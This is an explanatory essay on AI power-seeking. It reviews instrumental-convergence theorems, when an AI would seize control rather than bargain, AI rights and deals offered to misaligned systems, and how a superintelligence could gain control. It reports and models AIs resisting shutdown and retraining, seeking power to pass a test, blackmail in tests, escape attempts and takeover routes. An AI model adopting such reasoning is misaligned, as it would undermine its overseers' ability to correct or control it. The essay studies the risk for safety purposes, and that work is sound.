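Bostrom calls something convergent if having it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this does not follow. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his projects, but he is not trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, and what else it could do. Gallow adds that if "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles you can have without giving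 anything up. A forecast about AI needs a claim about what agents will pursue, which is much harder to establish than the claim that power is useful.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal examples with proofs. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known ones. It studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always finds the course of action with the highest total reward, though later rewards may count for less.

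They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, on average, over many possible reward functions. In symbols,

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

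Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or carry on, which lets it pick any of three others. Each end state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. All four are equally likely to have the highest reward, so carrying on is best 75 percent of the time. With 99 end states in place of the three, it would be best 99 percent of the time. If power is the average reward of the best end state the agent can still reach, the agent has a power of 0.5 after shutting down and 0.75 while it can still choose among the three. The agent usually avoids shutdown, even though it has no survival instinct, because most of the end states it might prefer can be reached only by carrying on.

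Now suppose training adds 0.5 to the shutdown reward. In half of all draws, shutdown is worth more than 1, and no alternative can beat it. In the other half, it is worth between 0.5 and 1, and the best of the three alternatives beats it about 53 percent of the time. Overall, carrying on is best only about 27 percent of the time, so a moderate change in how goals are distributed reverses the prediction.

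Turner and colleagues do not assume uniform draws, so their theorem still holds after this change. They take any distribution of goals and consider every version of it that can be made by swapping rewards between states. Under the conditions of the theorem, among the versions that favour one side or the other, most favour the larger set of options. In the example, the bonus of 0.5 could go on any of the four end states. If it goes on one of the three that the agent reaches by carrying on, carrying on is best about 91 percent of the time, so three of the four versions favour carrying on, as the theorem requires. But if developers choose the fourth version and put the bonus on shutdown, their agent usually shuts down. The theorem is about how many possible goals favour keeping options open, and does not give the probability that developers will produce one of them.

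Optimality is also a strong assumption, since no real system always finds the best plan. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency to seek power does not depend on it. Similar results hold for a wide range of procedures that people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, and for any procedure that depends only on expected utility (the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability). These results cover many more kinds of agent, but the argument still relies on counting goals.

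### Goals drawn at random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to choose either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those whose results are more certain. In one of his illustrations, the chances of it choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent. When one choice leads to another, he finds two other biases, towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or intelligence as such.

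The example with four end states shows how this result and that of Turner and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. If the choice is between shutting down and a complete plan of carrying on to one particular end state, each is equally likely to be better. Carrying on has an advantage only because three complete plans begin with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give Gallow's results limited weight because they expect dangerous power-seeking to involve a series of decisions, while most of his paper is about single ones. They think his short treatment of series does not contradict the thesis.

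Gallow would answer that having more choices later is not the same as surviving or having power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she chooses again. Many complete plans begin with playing and only one begins with stopping, so random desires make her more likely to pull the trigger. Gallow also suspects that a world without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. And even if she is biased towards a choice, she may still be very unlikely to make it. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

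The roulette result is odd because it treats a desire to play exactly four rounds as no less likely than a desire to stay alive. Nobody expects that of a system trained to do useful work. As Bales and colleagues note, Gallow's negative results depend on random desires, so they may also be a poor guide to the goals that future systems will have.

Tarsney also starts from random goals, but assumes less than Turner and colleagues about the agent's situation. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and cares only about the final outcomes. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting, so the thesis contains "at least an element of truth". He also proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a navy and a pharmaceutical laboratory each serve some goals that the other does not. Without knowing the agent's goals,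 nobody can say which would give it more power, so the thesis gives no basis for predicting which it would choose.

Tarsney argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked, no other option could serve its goals better, whatever they were, so the difficulty about the navy and the laboratory disappears. This matters because a superintelligence that could defeat humanity might have such an option. The argument applies less if the agent also cares about what it does along the way, which Tarsney's framework leaves out unless the outcomes include it. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, because he thinks alignment may not be hard.

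### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Goal preservation matters especially for safety, because an agent that protects its goals will resist developers who try to correct them. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose that Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and that a change of desires would make her choose *a*. She loses nothing by changing if she already prefers *a*, and she loses *b* if she prefers *b*, so she never gains from the change. If she also has random feelings about the change itself, she may sometimes welcome it, but the odds are still two to one that she keeps her desires.

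Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its goals. An agent that abandons a goal does not break this rule, because once it has abandoned the goal, the rule no longer requires it to take means to that goal. Someone who gives up on becoming a pianist is not irrational for no longer practising.

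A reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong argues that an AI may judge the whole future by its present values. Such an agent would count a change of goals as a loss before the change happens. The reply also predicts that developers will build systems like this, since humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that is not. This doesn't refute the paper's point about rationality, but it makes that point less reassuring, because training alone could lead a system to protect its goals. The timing problem also doesn't affect the other items on the list, since money and computers would help an agent pursue its current goals even if it would accept new ones later.

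### Goals that come from training

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, bases much of his criticism on the fact that developers do not pick goals at random. Suppose someone could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Three of the four acts are wrong, so most ways of shuffling the values assigned to them would favour a wrong one. That gives us no reason to expect a decent person to do any of the wrong ones.

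Thorstad also uses the counting method to reach the opposite conclusion about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example above, replacing the one shutdown state with nine sheep-counting end states would reduce the chance that carrying on is best from 75 to 25 percent. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for the objection that a sophisticated agent would not treat nine ways of counting sheep as nine different outcomes. But if that objection is right, we can learn little about shutdown from counting states either. Otherwise, developers could use Dreamland as an easy safeguard.

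An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and MIRI's Nate Soares, deals more directly with resources. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe and adds up how well things go in each, giving some regions more weight than others. It moves resources to wherever they do most for its goals, even if that drains a region to which it is indifferent. This would be a disaster for humans living in a region with little weight. But Thorstad points out that designers set the weights in this model, and would naturally give the human region a large one. The agent would then drain other regions for our benefit.

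Defenders can answer that developers may not be able to set the weights they want, because training gives them poor control over a system's goals. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the difficulty of alignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers how severe the misalignment would have to be. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, he says, but hardly dangerous. To disempower humanity, a system would have to see far too little wrong with doing so, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the wrong. He doubts that imperfect training would produce such extreme goals in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to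 cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do. The blackmail tests and the Hugging Face attack showed how far a model's conduct can differ from its stated scruples. An agent may know what is right without being moved by it, a distinction Thorstad draws in his earlier paper. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the more general claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. So Thorstad's optimism about moral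 understanding is not well supported, but he is right that the theorems give no reason to expect goals as bad as the argument requires, and that reason has to come from evidence about training.

### Agents that do not pursue goals consistently

Much of this debate assumes an agent that maximises expected utility or something close to it. Such an agent ranks all outcomes on a single scale and takes every opportunity to get a higher-ranked one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no physical system can do this, because the calculations are too large. A system can also promote some result in many circumstances without taking every chance to do so. She imagines a range of thermostats that go to increasing lengths to control the temperature. The simplest one turns the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also controls the windows. The most extreme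 one upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees.

Grace calls systems that fall well short of maximising a goal "weak pseudo-agents". A household robot might keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would never look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. Customers might prefer such a robot, because if a zealous maximiser does damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, it will cause its owner trouble long before it threatens the world. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways.

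Some people think that weak agents would still turn into strong ones, and they usually support this with a "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It starts with a pear. A trader sells it an orange for the pear and a penny, swaps the orange for a banana, sells it an apple for the banana and a penny, and then sells back the pear for the apple and a penny. The agent ends up with the pear it started with and three fewer pennies. Preferences that expose an agent to losses like this are called incoherent. The coherence argument is that any process that makes agents more effective will remove such preferences, so sufficiently advanced systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

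Tarsney assumes a maximiser in his own proofs, but he is sceptical of this argument. One problem is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can avoid the loss by refusing any fruit that it likes less than one it has already given up. It would then buy the orange, accept the banana and turn down the apple, so the trader could not lead it round in a circle. Another problem, raised by Grace, is that the agent might notice that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decide to value them equally. Its preferences would be no more coherent than before, because it would still like pears better than apples and apples better than bananas. She guesses that most such repairs do help. But the argument leaves open the empirical questions of how quickly they would change a real system and how coherent a system has to be before it is dangerous.

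Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a system could be dangerous without being coherent. They consider an AI whose behaviour comes from many competing habits, each triggered by particular situations. Training keeps the habits that work, and these could include seeking power. They also expect very capable systems to plan, since planning is a flexible way to solve problems. A system that plans can work out how power would help it. They concede that inconsistent systems, and systems with limited goals, may be less likely to seek power in extreme ways.

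Evidence since 2022 partly supports each side. Grace sketched several futures, including one in which people mostly wanted systems that transform an input in a known way, without trying to bring anything about. Developers have since built agents that work towards a result for days. The Hugging Face agents sought power to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they had a consistent goal beyond it, so power-seeking on this scale apparently does not require such a goal. However, a system that maximised an open-ended goal would have had strong reason to plan to keep that power after the test.

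In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also doubts that power-seeking is inevitable. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe a tendency among possible goals, so any particular system may be an exception. But the argument that AI might take over does not require power-seeking to be inevitable. If companies built dozens of advanced systems and one in ten seriously sought power, the danger would be real even though most of the systems were harmless.

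### From some power to total control

An agent with a strong tendency to seek power might still stop well short of trying to take over the world. Thorstad wants to be paid every month, and money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most find the prospect unappealing, whatever their chances. The argument for takeover needs what he calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power, or something like it, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without trying to obliterate all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

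According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, and that extreme amounts of power do not generally promote a goal better than moderate amounts. For example, an AI that runs a bakery needs ovens and flour, but controlling the world's wheat might hinder its baking more than help it.

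Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the scope of the goal, as with Bales's stock-trading system. For an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure", extreme power would be better than moderate power. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. They also think that an AI with a better, more specialised method might seek power as well, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in less urgent ways. They argue that disempowering humanity would bring a sufficiently superior AI very large benefits with little downside.

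This last argument assumes that the costs are low, which is an assumption about the agent's desires because, as Gallow points out, a cost is something an agent does not want. A system might be able to defeat humanity easily and still mind doing it. We can't infer from human behaviour how common such scruples would be, since hardly anyone has had the opportunity to take control of humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that many people would do so if they could do it securely, while Thorstad thinks that most would not want to, but both views are guesses.

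Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude only that the argument from instrumental convergence is credible given current research, and say that establishing it would probably take extensive empirical evidence. They add that misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous even if the argument failed. If we learned that aliens able to enslave or annihilate us were on their way, we would not feel safe just because every theory about their intentions was flawed.

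An AI's scruples are more likely to restrain it when it has less to gain from taking control. An agent with limited goals would gain little from total control, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to stop it. Tarsney finds the thesis most predictive for an agent with open-ended goals and a realistic chance of near-total control. Unless such an agent minds what it would have to do to people, its main reasons to hold back are that it might fail or might be able to negotiate a good deal instead.

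## When seizing control would beat making a deal

An AI that could try to seize control has to compare a gamble with what it can get peacefully.

### The decision rule

Let C be the value to the agent of cooperating with humans, W the value of winning control, and F the value of trying and failing. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. That is more than C whenever

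p > (C − F) / (W − F)

The fraction is a threshold. Below it the agent does better by cooperating, and above it by attempting a takeover.

Suppose an agent values a failed takeover at 0 (F) and a successful one at 1 (W), and values every extra unit of resources equally. If humans offer it 1 percent of the world's resources for cooperating, the value of cooperating (C) is 0.01, so it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 1 percent. A second agent has goals that are easy to meet, and the same offer gives it 95 percent of the value of a successful takeover. Its C is 0.95, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 95 percent.

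Failure may be much worse than getting nothing. If the first agent disliked failing as much as it would like winning, F would be −1 and its threshold would rise from 1 percent to about 50 percent. Scruples could also raise the threshold, by lowering W. If the agent minded the necessary lying and killing so much that victory was worth only 0.02 to it, its threshold would be 50 percent even with F at 0. If victory was worth less than 0.01, even certain success would be worse than a deal.

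An AI deciding whether to seize control would rely on its own estimate of its chance of success. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that this estimate is reasonably accurate. An overconfident AI might try to seize control too early and fail, which could give humans a useful warning.

Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, divides the choice into similar parts. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI risk, himself included, have often given too little attention to this kind of comparison. For an AI to attempt a takeover, everything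 it cares about, taken together, has to favour the attempt, not just the part that power would serve.

Carlsmith also lists conditions that must hold before the comparison matters. The AI's plans must drive its behaviour, it must stick to them, and they must include the option of seizing power. It must also care about results in the world far enough ahead to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that roughly meet these conditions, because they want AI that can run a business or carry out a week-long coding project. He is much less sure that the incentives will favour takeover, even for superintelligent agents.

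### What superintelligence changes

The easy-to-satisfy agent looks safe because a 95 percent chance of conquering the world is rare, but a superintelligence might have one. Carlsmith argues that if takeover were very easy, and possible in many different ways, most of the reasons for restraint would weaken together. The AI would hardly need to worry about failure, and if it had scruples about some methods, it could probably choose others. Even a slight preference for a world it controlled over the best peaceful alternative would then be enough.

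Even a modest goal might produce that preference. Bostrom imagined an AI that is given the task of making one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded.

The paperclip case assumes that the AI barely minds taking over and is almost certain to succeed. The easy-to-satisfy agent gains only 0.05 by winning, so it will never try if it minds the takeover itself by more than that. The agent that wants everything gains 0.99, so its scruples would have to be about twenty times as strong to deter it. Modest goals and mild scruples therefore protect people much better together than either does alone. A clever AI might still find a route to power that its scruples don't cover, such as misleading people in ways it doesn't count as lying. Carlsmith replies that developers with good control over an AI's scruples could block most such routes and add an aversion to takeover itself.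 Such control is a big assumption, because training currently controls a system's goals poorly.

Superintelligence may also lower C. Humans can offer their labour and property, but their labour is worth less to a system that does nearly everything better. They can also promise to leave the AI alone, but it may not believe them. Suppose the second agent gets its 95 percent if humans keep their promises and nothing if they break them. If it thinks both outcomes are equally likely, C falls to 0.475, and so does its threshold.

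This effect on C is less certain than the effect on the chance of success. An AI that could win at any time can wait and take over only if humans break their word, so its own strength guarantees the deal. Distrust is more dangerous when the AI will soon lose its advantage because a rival system is about to appear or its developers plan to retrain it.

### Short-term and cautious goals

Many useful jobs give an AI no reason to seek control of the world. Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to hack into extra computers, let alone overthrow a government. He sees no strong commercial argument for building systems that care about the future without any time limit. But some jobs need fairly long time horizons, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow for five years. Training can also produce a long horizon by accident.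 For example, a system trained to be harmless may come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

An agent can also value each additional resource less the more it already has. Suppose its satisfaction is the square root of its share of the world's resources. A guaranteed 1 percent share then gives it a satisfaction of 0.1, so it needs a 10 percent chance of success before it will gamble on seizing everything. A guaranteed 25 percent share gives it 0.5 and raises the threshold to 50 percent. Such an agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a safe share to a gamble with the same average result. Most people treat large sums of money this way.

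However, risk aversion gives an AI an extra reason to choose takeover if cooperation leaves it exposed to shutdown and takeover looks safe. Developers who wanted risk aversion to discourage takeover would have to make cooperation safe for the AI as well as rewarding.

### Why fighting is usually wasteful

War destroys resources that both sides could have used. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 percent on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

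The same reasoning applies when one side is far stronger. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 percent of resources, fighting would give it an expected 98 percent or so of the original resources and humans about 1 percent. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave the AI 98.5 percent and humans 1.5 percent. If humans knowingly accepted such terms and the AI kept them, this would not be a takeover as defined here, although humans would have given up most of their influence over the world. A bargain is therefore still possible in principle, but it would be very bad for humans and leave little room for mistakes about who would win.

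Some critics of the takeover argument go further and expect AIs to get rich within the law. If a system worked much better than any human, it could sell its labour and soon own far more than people do, without the risk and expense of a revolt. It would then have reason to support secure property rights, and perhaps even ones that protect the weak, since newer systems will eventually outclass it. One reason young people do not confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty is that they expect to be old themselves.

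But a group can respect its own members' property without respecting anyone else's. European settlers in North America had courts and land titles while they took land from the people already living there. AIs might do the same if they could tell humans from machines and agree on whose property to respect. They also might not get rich. Competition from other AIs could keep the price of their work low, and under current law whatever they earn belongs to their owners.

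### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, think this lack of legal standing makes conflict more likely. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI has a reason to resist, and the police and the state would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

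| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects to lose everything. A peace treaty would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won a war.

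Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, as companies can. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and the two sides can then make another. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Each side therefore does best by continuing to trade, if it expects the other to do the same.

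The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000. Trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent.

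The arithmetic is the same if the AI cares equally about all future trades but thinks each one might be the last. With one trade a day, a 0.06 percent risk per trade comes to about a one in five chance each year that humans end the arrangement. An AI that thought it was more likely than that to be replaced would do better to attack. The payoffs are illustrative, so this figure is not a forecast. But it shows that the benefits of trade depend heavily on how confident the AI is that it will still be around to enjoy them, and AI companies now replace their models often.

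A second weakness, which matters more for superintelligence, is that in the model the gains from trade keep growing while the winner of a war gets a fixed prize. A victorious AI could keep the factories running and build more of them, so it would lose only what humans would have added.

That might not be much, but Salib and Goldstein argue that it could stay above zero for a long time. They describe a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That half hour would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300 even though the accountant is slower. In the same way, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers while it did something more valuable.

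Unlike the lawyer, an AI may be able to copy itself instead of hiring someone to do the other work. The lawyer also has no use for the land and energy that keep the accountant alive, but an AI might. If it could do more with those resources than a human could ever produce for it, human labour would give it no reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation breaks down for an AI of unlimited power. Their main argument concerns systems within a wide margin of human ability, though they think some superintelligent systems might still need human partners. They also mention deterring an attack with a system that automatically destroys valuable resources after an AI takeover. This would reduce W, but a superintelligence might disable the system, and an accident with it could itself be catastrophic.

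### Why bargains break down

Even if peace nearly always does less damage than war, two sides may still fight because they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Political scientists often explain wars in these two ways. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs of broadly human ability. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret its inner workings, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information.

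Trust is harder still when the balance of power is changing. Suppose developers promise a misaligned AI that they will not retrain it. Next year they may have a better model and no need of the old one. An AI that promises not to seize power may likewise be much stronger by then, with less reason to keep its word. Each side can foresee this and has a motive to act against the other while it still can. Thucydides gave a similar explanation of the Peloponnesian War, which he thought became inevitable because Athens's growing power alarmed Sparta.

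A weak AI can therefore be dangerous even when it is unlikely to succeed. If it expects retraining to erase its goals, cooperation is worth almost nothing to it, so even a very small chance of success can make seizing control worth attempting. It may prefer a 2 percent chance of escape to losing its goals, whether those goals are modest or unlimited. Such attempts would usually fail, but a developer that runs many systems like this for years would give them many chances. An AI that expects to grow stronger has the opposite incentive, to behave well until its chance of success has risen.

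### Offering a deal to a misaligned system

Since 2025 Lukas Finnveden and other AI safety researchers have proposed that developers make credible offers to systems that may be misaligned. A developer could tell an AI that if it reveals its real goals and works honestly, the developer will later spend a certain sum on whatever the AI wants. This is meant to raise C while the AI's chance of winning is still low. In return, developers might learn that something had gone wrong and get help making later systems safe.

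How much a developer would have to offer in such a deal depends on the AI's goals. Suppose the AI has a 2 percent chance of taking over and gets nothing it values if it fails. If it values every unit of resources equally, it will want more than 2 percent of everything, which no company could provide. If it is easy to satisfy, a modest budget might be enough. The least ambitious systems would therefore accept the smallest offers. The offer needed also grows as systems improve, so a developer would have to make it well before superintelligence.

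The AI would also have to believe the offer. Developers regularly put models in invented situations, as Anthropic did in its blackmail tests, and a model that knows this may assume a generous offer is another test. The law does not protect it either, since its owner could break a promise to it without penalty. To make their offers more credible, developers could set money aside with an independent trustee and establish a way of speaking to models in which they never lie. They could also promise to fund the AI's goal rather than pay the AI itself, so that retraining it would not cancel the debt.

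Humans, in turn, can't be sure that the AI will keep its side of a deal. It might accept the payment and then quietly do bad work, or invent a confession to get paid. The developer would need to check the AI's claims, and some are easier to check than others. For example, the developer can test whether a security hole the AI reveals is real, but can't test the AI's claim that it has no other secrets in the same way.

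Carlsmith recommends combining several tools, one of which is making peaceful cooperation more attractive to an AI. Developers can also restrict what the AI can do, strengthen its scruples and reduce its ambition, much as societies prevent crime by locking doors and teaching children that stealing is wrong. He adds that there may be moral reasons to treat AIs well in any case. Making a failed takeover more painful for the AI would also raise the threshold for attempting one, but he urges great caution about this for both ethical and prudential reasons.

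### One ambitious system among many

An offer that satisfies most AIs may not satisfy all of them. If the world contained 100 different systems, and each independently had a 2 percent chance of being one that no deal humans could reasonably offer would satisfy, the chance of at least one such system would be about 87 percent. That figure is probably too high for systems that share a design, because copies of one model are likely to have similar goals. For 100 copies, the chance would be closer to 2 percent, but if one copy could not be satisfied, the other 99 might not be either.

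One ambitious system is enough for a takeover only if it can win alone or find allies. Carlsmith notes that AIs with different goals would have to share control, and that anyone who predicts such an alliance should explain why its members would not prefer a deal with humans. Suppose ten AIs plan to divide the world equally, and each thinks the plot has an even chance of success. If failure is worth nothing to them and they value each unit of resources equally, membership is worth 5 percent of the world to each. Humans could offer 6 percent to the first one that exposed the plot. One of them might well accept, but only if it trusted humans to keep their promise once the danger had passed.

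## How a superintelligence could gain control

An AI that no deal would satisfy is dangerous only if it could gain effectively all power over the world, which no army or government has ever done. Bales and colleagues give three reasons to think AI systems might do this: they could be far more capable than people, there could be very many of them, and people might voluntarily give them power because the systems do useful work.

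### Where the advantage could come from

Most accounts begin with the quality of a superintelligence's thinking. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, summarises Bostrom's version, in which the system can design better AI, break into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly and invent new weapons. It also plans well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. To win, it would only need to do these things better than its human opponents. Grace, who doubts much of the takeover argument, accepts that AI can probably beat humans at competitive tasks.

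Speed is a separate advantage. Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If a political crisis lasted a week, such a system would have the equivalent of ten weeks to two years to think about it. Amodei adds that the physical world may slow it down, since it would still have to wait for deliveries and replies.

A developer can also run as many copies of a model as its hardware allows. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of AI, explains in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that copying software is free, but every extra computer costs money.

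Copies of one model may also cooperate more easily than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and perhaps the same goals. Human conspirators have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep it secret. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. This may exaggerate how alike the copies would be. If a model's goals come mostly from its instructions, copies with different instructions might have different goals. The Hugging Face agents, nearly all copies of one model, organised an attack together, but about 500 of the 1,200 did not join.

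Finally, an AI needs machines and money to affect the physical world. Karnofsky thinks AIs could earn money by trading and research, recruit human allies, and operate robots remotely. He expects companies to give AIs much of this power themselves, because it will be profitable to put AI in charge of vehicles, factories and perhaps weapons. He argues that we would worry about a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet, even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

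### Numbers without genius

Karnofsky's own argument does not assume superintelligence. He supposes that AIs are only about as capable as humans and that, for whatever reason, they work together to overthrow us. There could be an enormous number of them, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and the same hardware can run the copies once training ends.

In his example, human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He bases the costs on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing such a system would need. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for

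10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, over 100 times the number in the US armed forces and reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

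This result depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If human-level AI took only 10^27 operations to train, the same division would give about 300,000 copies for a year. Training that needed less computation would produce the system sooner, but with fewer copies at first. However, companies own more hardware than any one training run uses, so all existing hardware is a better starting point for the estimate.

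The largest AI data center in operation, Colossus 2, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site could power about 630,000 chips. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 from 2022, and achieves 40 percent of it, the site could run about 2.5 million copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run one copy. Newer chips do more with the same power, so the real number could be several times higher. Amodei similarly expects that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a leading model could run millions of copies.

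At human speed, 2.5 million AI workers would be about as numerous as the US armed forces and reserves, far too few to rival humanity. At Amodei's speeds, they would do as much thinking as 25 to 250 million people, which is closer to Karnofsky's figure. The estimates vary so widely because nobody knows how much computing power a system with all the abilities of a remote worker would need.

Grace also objects that whether AIs could take over depends on both how much work they can do and how much of it they devote to their own ends. Most copies would spend most of their time on the work people gave them. If 2.5 million copies secretly diverted 1 percent of their effort, they would have the equivalent of 25,000 full-time workers. That might be enough to run a large intelligence operation, but not to fight the world's armies. Karnofsky's calculation supports the claim that AIs of human ability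 could become a serious force if they were united, but he assumes they would be, and some might side with people instead.

### Cortés and Pizarro

A small force can also win. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that small groups with moderately better technology have conquered huge societies within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his own army. The Aztecs then drove him out of the capital and killed many of his men, but he returned with a large army of local allies and took the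 city in 1521.

Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and took him hostage. Pizarro later killed the emperor and governed through puppet rulers.

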